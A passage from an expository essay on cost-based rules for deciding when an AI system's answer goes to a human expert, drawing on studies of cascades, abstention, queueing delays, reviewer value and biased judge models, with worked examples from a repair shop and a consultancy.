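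Park and colleagues tested the idea on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. Half the answers were correct and half contained an error of a known type. When only 144 answers could be reviewed, ranking by risk and ranking by review value both caught nearly as many wrong answers as possible. But ranking by risk caught about 43 errors that could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with about 102 for ranking by review value. When both rankings used the same risk scores from a stronger checker, ranking by review value still had an advantage, but it was smaller.

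One run of the review-value ranking shows where the reviews went:

| Type of error | Correctability | Impact | Wrong answers | Reviewed | Correctable from evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 60 | 56 | 60 |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 60 | 13 | 32 |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 120 | 45 | 0 |
| Overstated scope | 0.09 | 2 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

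The result follows partly from the study's design, because Park and colleagues chose the correctability scores by type of error, and whether an error counts as corrected also depends largely on its type. They kept the two definitions separate, and when they changed the scores at random by up to 0.3, the review-value ranking still did better 84.3% of the time. But the study used no human reviewers, and every review had the same cost. It shows what a reviewer could gain if these scores were right. A shop would still have to find out which errors its technicians can fix and how long that takes.

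The review-value ranking also left more harm in place by another measure. Weighted by impact, unreviewed wrong answers made up a larger share of the total than under the risk ranking. The review-value ranking selected almost every wrong number for review, although these errors had the lowest impact, and none of the overstated claims.

That trade is reasonable only if all a reviewer can do is correct the answer. The main measure gave no credit for withholding a bad answer or passing it to someone else. A technician who can't diagnose the laptop from the customer's message can still stop a draft that recommends charging a swollen battery, and ask the customer to bring the machine in. For a deferral rule, correctability should therefore mean the chance that the reviewer can improve the outcome by any available action. By that definition, the battery draft goes to the front of the review queue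 even though nobody can repair it from the customer's message.

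## The cost of wrong answers, waiting and busy experts

An expert's time has a market price, but a deferral rule also needs to know what a wrong answer costs and what it costs to keep someone waiting. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put all of these in dollars. They score a system by its average reward per query, where the reward is

r = −[C + λ_L·L + λ_E·1{error} + λ_A·1{abstention}]

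C is the cost of running the models, and L is the delay. An abstention is a query that the system leaves unanswered or passes to a person.

They define each of the three prices as the most the organization running the system would pay for an improvement. The price of error, λ_E, is for avoiding one error, the price of latency, λ_L, is for getting an answer one second sooner, and the price of abstention, λ_A, is for avoiding one unanswered query. They suggest that an error in a hospital's medical notes might cost over $100 and a minute's delay $1. For a shop's search engine, an error might cost only $1, but a delay of a tenth of a second drives customers away.

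If every answer either passes or fails, λ_E plays the role of V, the value of a full unit of quality. Let e_m and e_e be the chances that the model's answer and the expert's answer are unacceptable. Deferring then pays when

λ_E(e_m − e_e) > (c_e − c_m) + λ_L(L_e − L_m)

Suppose the draft for the customer with the dead laptop has a 30% chance of being unacceptable, a technician's reply has a 5% chance, and an unacceptable reply costs the shop $20. Deferring to the technician prevents $5 of expected losses, which is more than the technician's $4 cost. But if the technician's reply arrives an hour later and each minute of waiting costs 2 cents, deferring costs $5.20 in total, and the shop should send the draft.

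When a person answers the query, the price of abstention, λ_A, has to include the cost of that person's time, delay and mistakes, because the reward has no separate terms for them. In the example, λ_A is $4 + $1.20 + 0.05 × $20 = $6.20, slightly more than the $6 that the shop expects to lose by sending the draft.

### Estimating the price of an error

Few organizations know what they would pay to avoid an error. Zellinger and Thomson work through an estimate for medical diagnosis, using published figures on malpractice suits:

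- A suit costs about $500,000.
- Two-thirds of suits follow a genuine error.
- A doctor faces a suit about once in 13.5 years, or once in roughly 100,000 diagnoses.
- About one diagnosis in 100 is wrong.

By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an error leads to a suit is (2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100), or 1 in 1,500. Multiplying by $500,000 gives $333 per error, but the same passage also gives a figure of "about $1,000". To be worth its cost, a $50 doctor's review has to lower the chance of an error by 15 percentage points if an error costs $333, and by 5 points if it costs $1,000.

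The estimate assumes that every claim ends in an average payout, which makes it too high. A bigger problem is that it counts only payouts, so it assigns no cost to 1,499 of every 1,500 errors. If the average misdiagnosis also did $5,000 of harm to the patient, the cost per error would be $5,333 instead of $333. A hospital that uses the lower figure counts only its own legal risk and will defer far fewer cases than its patients would want.

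### When a cascade of models is worth its errors

Zellinger and Thomson used these prices to test whether a cascade does better than sending every query straight to the stronger model. Their questions came from the hardest level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The first model was Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B or GPT-4.1, and the second was always Qwen3 235B, which, unlike the others, reasons at length before it answers. After answering, the first model judged whether its answer was correct, and the cascade deferred to Qwen3 if the probability of "yes" was too low. They tuned this cutoff on 250 questions and tested it on another 250.

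| Price of waiting | Price of error above which Qwen3 alone usually did better |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.10 |
| $0.50 a minute | $10 |
| $10 a minute | $1,000 |

A simple formula explains most of this pattern. If a cascade saves s dollars and t minutes per query but raises the error rate by δ, the stronger model alone is better when

λ_E > (s + λ_L·t)/δ

For example, a cascade might save half a cent and one minute per question but get an extra 5% of questions wrong. The crossover is $0.10 if waiting is free, about $10 if it costs $0.50 a minute and about $200 if it costs $10 a minute. The last figure in the table is higher, probably because Zellinger and Thomson retuned the cascades for each set of prices. When errors cost more, a cascade can defer more often, which reduces δ.

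The savings were small partly because Qwen3 cost only $0.88 per million output tokens, less than the first models, which cost $0.90, $3 and $8. The cascades could save money only because the first models wrote much shorter answers. A cascade with a larger price gap between its models could be worth using at a higher price of error.

Zellinger and Thomson conclude that anyone automating meaningful human work should usually use the most powerful model available, because its running costs are tiny compared with the cost of errors. This is reasonable advice for choosing between models that cost a few cents per query, but it doesn't extend to human experts. A technician who costs $4 per query has to prevent at least one $20 error in every five deferred queries to break even.

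The paper gives conflicting figures for the error price at which reasoning models become a better choice than ordinary ones. If waiting is free, that price is $0.01 in the abstract and conclusion but $0.20 in the body. If waiting costs $10 a minute, it is $10 in the introduction but $100 in the body. The first conflict hardly matters for professional work, where most errors cost far more than $0.20, but the second would matter to a business whose errors cost $50.

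### The exception, and who graded it

The cascade with Llama 3.1 405B as its first model did much better than the others. It beat Qwen3 alone at most combinations of prices, including error prices up to $10,000. Yet Llama 3.1 405B was worse than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B when each answered alone.

Zellinger and Thomson explain this by how well the model recognized its own mistakes. Let d be the share of queries that the cascade defers, D the event of deferring, E₁ and E₂ the events that the first and second models are wrong, and e₁ and e₂ their error rates. The cascade's error rate is

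(1 − d)·e₁ + d·e₂ + Cov(D, E₂) − Cov(D, E₁)

The first two terms give the error rate of a cascade that defers at random. Suppose the first model is wrong on 40 questions in 100, the second is wrong on 10, and the cascade defers half. Random deferral gives 25 errors. If the deferred half contains 35 of the first model's 40 mistakes, Cov(D, E₁) is 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.15, and errors fall to 10. But if 8 of the second model's 10 mistakes are also on deferred questions, Cov(D, E₂) is 0.03 and the total is 13.

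Cov(D, E₁) was highest for Llama 3.1 405B. This is some evidence that it checked its own answers well, but the maximum possible covariance also rises with a model's error rate until that rate reaches 50%.

The more serious problem is that Llama 3.1 405B also graded every answer. If it is highly confident in one of its own wrong answers, it may keep the answer as the first model and then mark it correct as the grader. Zellinger and Thomson acknowledge this but expect the effect to be limited, because the grader could see the reference answer. However, the grading prompt in their appendix contains only the problem and the proposed solution. If they used that prompt, the grader had almost the same task as the first model.

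The result at $10,000 per mistake makes this more of a concern. One extra mistake in 250 questions costs an average of $40 per question, more than the cascade could plausibly save in running costs and waiting. So the cascade must have had no more recorded errors than Qwen3 alone. Llama may have solved some problems that Qwen3 got wrong, or it may have passed some of its own wrong answers. A program could settle this by comparing the final numbers with the reference answers, because every test question had a numerical answer.

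### Abstaining before the last model

A cascade with a human expert at the end can skip the stronger model when that model is also likely to fail. Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, give each model two cutoffs. If its confidence is high it answers, if its confidence is low it defers to the next model, and if its confidence is very low the whole system abstains. They choose the cutoffs to minimize

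P(error without abstention) + λ_c·E[cost] + λ_a·P(abstention)

where both prices are relative to the price of an error.

Across six benchmarks, letting every model abstain, rather than only the last one, lowered this loss by an average of 2.2%. Running costs fell by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%, while abstentions rose by 4.1%. On individual benchmarks, the change in loss ranged from a 2% increase to a 7.3% decrease.

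The savings depend on how well the first model predicts when the stronger one will abstain. Suppose the stronger model would abstain on 30% of queries, and the first model catches a fifth of these with 80% precision. It then stops 7.5% of all queries early, including some that the stronger model would have answered, which make up 1.5% of all queries. If the first model costs a tenth as much as the stronger one, running costs fall by 6.75%. But if technicians answer the abstained queries at $4 each, the extra 1.5% adds 6 cents to the average cost of a query, which could easily exceed the saving on models.

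### One price for errors of different severity

Errors in free text vary in severity. GDPval's graders rated some of the GPT-5 work that lost to human experts' work as catastrophic and some as merely subpar. If every error carries the same average penalty, a system can defer to an expert when its error would be minor and answer on its own when its error would be severe.

Suppose 95% of the shop's errors are minor and cost $2, and 5% are dangerous and cost $1,000. The average price is $51.90. Here are two queries that the shop could defer to a technician who costs $4 and makes no mistakes:

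| Query | Chance of error | Cost of that error | Expected loss | Expected loss at the average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | 10% | $2 | $0.20 | $5.19 |
| Swollen battery | 3% | $1,000 | $30.00 | $1.56 |

If the shop uses the average cost of a wrong answer, it pays a technician to check its opening hours and sends the battery advice unchecked. If it uses the actual costs, it pays the technician to check the battery advice and sends the opening hours unchecked.

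In its general form, Zellinger and Thomson's reward can include any number of yes-or-no events, each with its own price. The shop could therefore treat minor and dangerous errors as two events, and multiply the price of each by its probability for the given query. This requires a rule that can predict the kind of error as well as the chance of one, but even a crude classifier that flags questions about batteries would solve the problem in the example.

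The average cost of an error is also hard to estimate because dangerous errors are rare but account for $50 of the $51.90. If the shop examined 100 errors and found five dangerous ones, the true share could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%, and the average cost from about $20 to $112. If a judge model labels the errors, its mistakes add to this uncertainty. Deliberately looking for dangerous errors is therefore more reliable than waiting for them to turn up in a random sample.

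### The simplest threshold for review

With one price of error, c_mis, and a reviewer who costs c_rev and catches every mistake, Chow's rule applies. Review pays when p, the model's chance of being right, satisfies

p < 1 − c_rev/c_mis

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) calculated that reviewing a content moderation decision costs about 0.64 times as much as an error. They based the cost of review on reviewers' time and hourly pay, and the cost of an error on the revenue lost when customers leave because of undetected mistakes. By the simple rule, a person should check a decision only if the model is less than 36% likely to be right. A platform would therefore let many decisions stand even though they are probably wrong.

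If reviewers catch only a share k of the errors, review is worthwhile only when the chance of an error exceeds 0.64/k. This threshold is 80% at k = 0.8. At k = 0.6 it exceeds 100%, so review is never worthwhile. The threshold is higher still if reviewers sometimes overturn correct decisions.

Bachar and colleagues used a different formula, which adds a penalty of c_mis for each error the system misses and subtracts c_mis for each error that review catches. This double-counts the benefit of catching an error and halves the break-even point, so review is worthwhile once the chance of an error exceeds 32%. The cutoffs they tuned were near 0.5, but a predictor score of 0.5 doesn't mean a 50% chance of being right, because they had removed many correct decisions from the predictor's training data.

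The double counting also makes the savings look much larger than they are. Their predictor combines the model's token probabilities, its stated confidence, and flags for missing evidence or unclear policy. They report that when GPT-4o-mini moderated short texts, the predictor cut costs from $127 without review to $38, a reduction of 70%. The test included 150 wrong decisions, and the published accuracy figures imply that the system sent 105 of these to reviewers, along with 43 correct ones. If an error costs 1 and a review costs 0.64, the total is 150 without review and 45 + 0.64 × 148 = 140 with the system, a saving of about 7%.

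The predictor still did much better than the usual confidence scores. The best confidence score sent 331 decisions to review and missed about 33 errors, for a cost of about 245, which was worse than having no review. Bachar and colleagues note that real costs vary with the severity of the error and the reviewer's expertise.

### Whether models respond to stated costs

A language model could decide for itself when to defer if someone told it the losses from wrong answers and from deferring. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested this on yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. The prompt described a case and stated how accurate a simple prediction rule was on similar cases. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

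They first mentioned no costs, and estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. If a model were minimizing expected cost, this threshold would equal 1 − 1/R, where R is the cost of an error divided by the cost of escalating. The last column converts each threshold into the R it implies:

| Model | Threshold | Implied R |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
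| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100% means that the fitted escalation rate stays above 50% even at perfect accuracy. For a shop that pays $4 for a technician and loses $20 on an error, R is 5 and the right threshold is 80%. Qwen3.5-397B's threshold happens to be close to that. Replacing GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would greatly change the shop's deferral policy, even with the same prompt.

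DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then added a sentence stating that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which makes the right threshold 75%. They also tried giving the models more reasoning. The table shows how often each model made the right choice between acting and escalating:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No stated cost | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated cost | 63.9% | 75.8% |
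| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Stated cost and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The paper's introduction claims that stating the cost has no effect by itself. This is roughly true for Qwen, but GPT-5-mini improved by 11.1 percentage points from this alone. Both models did best when they were given the cost and more room to reason about it, though GPT-5-mini still chose wrongly about one time in eight.

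DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju corrected the arithmetic by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of taking the accuracy from the prompt, multiplying the error rate by R and comparing the result with 1. The fine-tuned model chose correctly at least 98% of the time, even on a type of task absent from its training data. When they removed the stated accuracy from the prompt, the model generated an unsupported figure, usually between 75% and 85%. Its overall score fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as escalating.

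A deployed model is rarely given a reliable figure for its own accuracy, and the models estimated theirs poorly. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but for particular kinds of cases they were up to 38 points too low or 27 points too high. If a model is overconfident by 10 points, a 75% threshold is in effect a 65% threshold. It makes more sense to use the model only for a confidence signal, check that signal against graded answers, and have ordinary software multiply by the costs.

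### Waiting for a busy expert

The penalty for latency is simple to apply when the expert is another model, because one query usually doesn't slow down the next. When the expert is a person, every deferral can also delay later queries.

Suppose one technician takes an average of S minutes per query and is busy a share ρ of the time, called the load. If queries arrive at random and handling times follow an exponential distribution (many short jobs and a few long ones), the average time from deferral to reply is S/(1 − ρ). The average number of queries waiting or in progress is ρ/(1 − ρ). Differentiating this by the arrival rate shows that one more deferral adds S/(1 − ρ)² minutes across all queries, including its own. The table uses S = 10. Its last column shows the smallest gain in quality that justifies deferring if the technician costs $4, a full unit of quality is worth $20, and each minute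 of waiting costs 1 cent:

| Load | Average time per query | Total time added by one more deferral | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 0.22 |
| 80% | 50 minutes | 250 minutes | 0.33 |
| 90% | 100 minutes | 1,000 minutes | 0.70 |

At 90% load, a deferred query takes 100 minutes and adds a total of 900 minutes to other customers' waits. A shop that counted only each query's own time would require a gain of 0.25 and defer far too many queries. Deferring one-ninth fewer queries lowers the load from 90% to 80% and halves the average time per deferred query.

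The exact figures depend on how much handling times vary. If every query took exactly ten minutes, the average time, including the wait, would be 15 minutes at 50% load and 55 at 90%. The formulas also assume that customers never give up and that the shop doesn't bring in a second technician when the queue gets long.

### A threshold that follows the queue

An average load can't tell the shop whether the technician is free right now. Saketos and colleagues set the deferral threshold by the current length of the queue. In each round of their model, the system pays

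c_hold × (queries in the queue) + c_exp·1{defer} + c_e·1{send a wrong answer}

where c_hold is the cost of keeping one query waiting for one round, c_exp is the expert's fee and c_e is the price of error. Let h be the model's accuracy at its current level of confidence, and let M(b) be the expert's fee plus the expected rise in future costs from adding one query to a queue of length b. The best policy defers when c_e(1 − h) > M(b), or

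h < 1 − M(b)/c_e

The system calculates M(b) by working backwards from the last round. In the main tests, the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.03 for each round of waiting, the expert's fee is 0.25, and the expert has a 35% chance of finishing a query in each round. In the last round, the system should defer answers that are less than 69% likely to be right if the queue is empty, 52% if two queries are waiting, and 27% if five are. In earlier rounds the threshold never exceeds 69%, because a longer queue can also delay later deferrals.

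The waiting cost strongly affects who answers. In a simulation with an error cost of 2, Saketos and colleagues raised the waiting cost from 0.005 to 0.5. The average queue shrank from 2.84 queries to 0.23, the share of queries that the system deferred fell from 50% to 23%, and the share of correct replies fell from 91% to 81%.

### Learning only from deferred answers

The threshold rule needs h, which the system has to learn while it runs. It can learn only from the queries it defers, because the expert's answer eventually shows whether the model was right. When it sends the model's answer instead, nobody checks it.

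A greedy method, which uses the model's average accuracy so far to decide when to defer, can make an early mistake permanent. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time at some confidence level. There is a 16% chance that its first two reviewed answers are both correct. If they are, the method estimates an accuracy of 100% and stops deferring at that level, so it gets no more reviews that could correct the estimate. In one set of 100 simulated runs, the method's extra loss ranged from 11 to 10,658, where a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1. The runs that deferred less tended to do worse.

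Saketos and colleagues avoid this with a method called KL-PBD. For each level of confidence, it uses the lowest accuracy that is reasonably consistent with the reviews so far. This estimate starts at zero. In a run of 100,000 queries, two correct reviews out of two give an estimate of only 0.1%, and 20 out of 20 give about 50%. The system therefore keeps deferring until it has good evidence that the model is reliable. It still accounts for the queue, so it gathers less evidence when the expert is busy.

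The table shows each method's extra cost over 100,000 medical multiple-choice questions, compared with a policy that knows every h from the start. The model was Qwen3-4B:

| Method | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 |
| KL-PBD with less cautious estimates | 40 |
| Average accuracy so far | 2,237 |
| Model's confidence taken at face value | 2,579 |
| Cautious estimates that ignore the queue | 7,611 |

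On these questions, the model's confidence barely predicted its accuracy, which favors methods that learn. On a set of mathematics problems where another model's confidence was nearly accurate, using that confidence as reported led to a cost of 102, compared with 299 for KL-PBD and 115 for the less cautious version. An organization with a well-tested confidence signal may therefore gain little from a method that learns during use.

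With free text, the expert would have to score the draft's quality, which takes more work than ignoring the draft and writing a new reply. The shop learns about some of the bad drafts it sends because customers write back when advice fails. But customers who give up or don't notice the mistake stay silent, so the shop still needs to randomly check the drafts it sends.

Saketos and colleagues assume that handling times don't depend on the model's confidence, and suggest relaxing this assumption in future work. Queries on which the model has low confidence may also take a technician longer. A 30-minute query delays eight waiting customers by a total of 240 minutes, compared with 80 for a ten-minute query. The queries that benefit most from an expert may therefore also delay other customers the most.

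## One set of queries scored in six ways

Changing one term of the deferral loss can change which queries go to the expert. In this invented example, a consultancy has a model draft its answers and can pass any query to an expert. A perfect answer is worth $60, the expert's time costs $1 a minute, and the model's running cost is negligible.

| Query | Model's quality | Expert's quality | Minutes to write | Minutes to repair the draft |
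|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, factual lookup | 0.95 | 0.97 | 5 | 3 |
| B, contract summary | 0.80 | 1.00 | 20 | 8 |
| C, advice email | 0.60 | 0.90 | 15 | 12 |
| D, technical report | 0.20 | 0.90 | 50 | 35 |

For example, deferring the contract summary gains 0.20 × $60 = $12 from the better answer but costs $20 for the expert's time, so the net gain is −$8. *Meta-Router* (2025) uses a rule of the same form to choose between a cheap and an expensive model.

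The next table gives the net gains for six ways of scoring the queries. Each of scorings 2 to 6 differs from scoring 1 in one way.

| Scoring | A | B | C | D | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Linear credit | −$3.80 | −$8 | +$3 | −$8 | C |
| 2. Pass bar at 0.9 | −$5 | +$40 | +$45 | +$10 | B, C, D |
| 3. Judge adds 0.1 to the model's quality (up to 1) | −$6.80 | −$14 | −$3 | −$14 | None |
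| 4. Waiting costs $5 per deferral | −$8.80 | −$13 | −$2 | −$13 | None |
| 5. Expert repairs the draft | −$1.80 | +$4 | +$6 | +$7 | B, C, D |
| 6. Model's answer to D also does $30 of expected harm | −$3.80 | −$8 | +$3 | +$22 | C, D |

### Why the decisions change

With linear credit, only the advice email improves enough to justify the cost of the expert's time. With the pass bar, only answers that score at least 0.9 earn anything, so deferring the contract summary adds $60 of value instead of $12, even though neither answer has changed. The model's lookup already passes, so deferring it adds no value. The expert's answers to C and D only just pass, so with a bar of 0.91 the consultancy should defer only B.

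The biased judge adds 0.1 to the model's measured quality. This lowers the measured gain from deferring B, C and D by $6 each, which turns C's +$3 into −$3. The consultancy therefore doesn't defer C and loses the $3 it would have gained. The same bias would cost more with the pass bar. It would raise the measured quality of the contract summary's draft to 0.90, so the consultancy would send a draft that fails and give up a net gain of $40.

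Some real judges are much more biased than this. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked literature reviews written by people above those written by AI systems, but a Qwen judge gave the human reviews an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490. Under the usual Elo formula, a human review would practically never beat one from GPT-5.2, so a deferral rule trained on this judge would practically never ask a person. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), judge models scored a model's answers in a qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal higher than a human committee did. The judges and the committee roughly agreed about style, but the judges overlooked many legal and logical weaknesses. Their higher scores would distort deferral only if they were less generous to human candidates.

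However, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) compared human-written documents with AI rewrites of them in a search task and found no strong preference for the rewrites.

The waiting cost leads to the same decisions as the biased judge, but for a different reason. If a delay really costs $5, the consultancy is right to defer nothing and would lose money by deferring C. Any waiting cost above $3 keeps C with the model.

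Repairing a draft takes the expert less time than writing an answer, so B and D become worth the expert's attention and C's net gain doubles. The figures assume that the repaired draft is as good as the expert's own answer and that the minutes include reading the draft. The technical report is worth repairing even if the result is somewhat worse than the expert's own answer, as long as it scores at least 0.78.

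In the last scoring, the harm makes it more expensive to keep D. The other three queries are unaffected, so D joins C.

### What the wrong credit rule costs

Suppose the consultancy trains its rule with the pass bar, but its clients value quality linearly. The rule defers B, C and D, and its net gain at the linear values is −$8 + $3 − $8 = −$13. Deferring C alone would have gained $3. Training with the wrong score therefore costs the consultancy $16 over the four queries, and it would have done better with no expert.

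The opposite mistake costs more here. If clients really need a score of 0.9 but the consultancy uses linear credit, it defers only C and gives up $40 on the contract summary and $10 on the technical report.

A consultancy that doesn't know which credit rule is right can weigh the two for each query. Let p be the probability that the pass bar is right. Deferring B has an expected net gain of 40p − 8(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/6. For D, the expected net gain is 10p − 8(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 4/9. If the consultancy thinks there is a one-in-three chance that its clients need a score of 0.9, it should defer B and C and keep D.

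Two deferral rules can also have the same total utility but give different clients access to the expert. With linear credit, deferring B and C loses $5, and so does deferring C and D. A test that compares only total utility couldn't distinguish these rules, even though one sends the contract to the expert and the other sends the report. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found a similar pattern among trained routers. The best routers could choose different models on up to 70% of queries, yet the median differences in their accuracy were only 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. Each router got some queries right that another got wrong, and these differences nearly cancelled out.

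### Should the model keep its worst answer?

The technical report is by far the model's worst answer, but under linear credit it stays with the model. This is sound on the stated figures, because the expert would charge $50 to raise the report's value by $42, from $12 to $54. A client who wants rough background for an internal meeting might reasonably prefer the free draft.

The weakest figure is probably the $60. A technical report that takes an expert 50 minutes is likely to be worth more than a lookup that takes five. If a perfect report is worth more than $71.43, the consultancy should defer D. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated values from $12.59 to $4,114.20 for the 220 public tasks in GDPval, so a single value for every query can be far off.

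However, they calculated those values by multiplying the expert's time by a typical wage, so a deferral rule can't use them. At the consultancy's prices, a perfect technical report would be worth $50, exactly what it costs to write. Deferral would then be worthwhile only if the expert's answer scored more than 1 point higher than the model's, which is impossible on a quality scale from 0 to 1. The value has to be based on what the client gains from the report.

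Linear credit also sets the value of the worst possible report at zero, but some reports do damage. According to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment for a report that had cost 440,000 Australian dollars. The report contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment and references to papers that don't exist. The government department said the report's substance and recommendations still stood. A grader who looked mainly at the recommendations might therefore have given it a high score that didn't reflect the refund.

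Damage can occur even without a paying client. The Indian Express' *EY withdraws report over AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations* (2026) describes a study that the accounting firm EY published to market its cybersecurity business. EY took the study down after researchers found invented data and a citation to a McKinsey report that doesn't exist.

An expected harm of $30 has the same effect as lowering the score of D's draft from 0.20 to −0.30. The decision for D switches at only $8, the expected cost of a 1 in 375 chance of losing $3,000. The harm has to be something that the quality score leaves out. The score of 0.20 already deducts $48 for errors and omissions in the report, so adding the client's disappointment about them would count them twice.

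The consultancy could also refuse to send a report. Suppose refusing has no cost and no value. With the $30 of harm, sending the draft is worth $12 − $30 = −$18, and the expert's report is worth $54 − $50 = $4. So $18 of the $22 net gain in the table comes from not sending the draft, and the expert adds only $4. If the expert charged $1.10 a minute, the consultancy should turn the query down.

Keeping D therefore makes sense if the client knows the draft is rough and will check it before using it. If someone will rely on the report without checking it, the result more likely means that the loss is missing a penalty.

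### Checking the rule before using it

The consultancy can start by varying each price. The table gives the point at which each query switches under linear credit, with everything else unchanged:

| Query | Defer if a perfect answer is worth more than | Defer if the expert costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| A, factual lookup | $250 | $0.24 a minute |
| B, contract summary | $100 | $0.60 a minute |
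| C, advice email | $50 | $1.20 a minute |
| D, technical report | $71.43 | $0.84 a minute |

A 17% fall in the value of an answer would remove C, and a 20% rise would add D. Zellinger and Thomson recommend this kind of sensitivity table when prices are uncertain. They note that the best choice is often stable over a wide range, but that is not true of the decisions on C and D.

They also suggest averaging over the likely prices. Suppose a perfect technical report is equally likely to be worth $20 or $100. The average is still $60, so the average net gain from deferring D is still −$8 and the consultancy should keep D. But at $100, deferral would gain $20, so if asking the client what the report is for revealed its value, asking would be worth an average of $10 per report.

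Varying one price at a time can miss the effect of combining them. No query should be deferred when only the waiting cost is included, and three should go to the expert when only repair is included. With both included, the net gains for B, C and D are −$1, +$1 and +$2, so the expert should repair C and D.

Varying the fee for consulting an expert also tests whether a trained rule responds to it. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) did this on a weather time series from Jena, Germany. At a fee of 0.8, the system consulted an expert in 60.6% of rounds and had a total cost of 3.078, against 3.290 for the best competing method. At a fee of 6.4, its cost was 4.183, the same as for never consulting, while always consulting would have cost 8.898, so a rule that kept consulting at that fee would be faulty.

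Rescoring the chosen deferrals with a second method tests the quality scores. The decision on C changes if the judge overrates the model relative to the expert by 0.05. In Taberner-Miller's tests, two other judges' scores differed from the main judge's by an average of about 0.075 per answer. Some of that difference would cancel when calculating the gain, but it is large enough to put the decision on C in doubt.

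The second method should have different weaknesses from the first. When *ProactBench* (2026) used a GPT-5.4 judge on 50 conversations, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first, but judges from Anthropic and Moonshot both ranked Qwen3.5-397B first. Xue and colleagues saw no such reversal among their routers. For a consultancy with a human expert, blind grading by people is a better second method than grading by another language model, which may share the first judge's biases.

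Comparing the two sets of decisions is more informative than averaging the scores. When Taberner-Miller averaged three judges' scores, the mean gap between models fell from 0.0485 to 0.0338. The share of prompts with a gap large enough to act on, which the paper set at 0.05, fell from 31% to 17%. A consultancy that averaged its scores this way might defer fewer queries without finding out which judge was right.

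People should then inspect the queries that switch. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested how well eight judge models could tell whether sources supported the claims that cited them. Where the judges disagreed, their ranking changed and none reliably matched the final label, so the paper calls human adjudication essential. For C, people would check whether the expert's email is better by 0.30. For D, it would be more useful to ask what the client will do with the report.

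If too many queries switch, the consultancy has to choose which ones to have people verify. *AURA* (2026) uses a small set of human labels to select further comparisons for people to verify. Picking the queries with the smallest gap between the two scores may not work well, because Landesberg found that this gap was a weak guide to where a trusted label would help. Uncertainty estimates, such as how much the result changed under resampling, worked better but captured only 26% of the value of choosing perfectly. Landesberg considers random selection a strong alternative when the stakes are low.

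Some inspections should still be random, because a query won't switch if both scoring methods make the same mistake. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a method that combines judges' scores with randomized human audits. In one test, every judge's scores pointed the wrong way on the same cases, about 8% of the total. The method's estimates remained statistically valid because validity depends on the random audits. The judges' accuracy affects only how many human labels the method needs. The consultancy should therefore have people inspect a few factual lookups too, even though none of the six scorings defers them.
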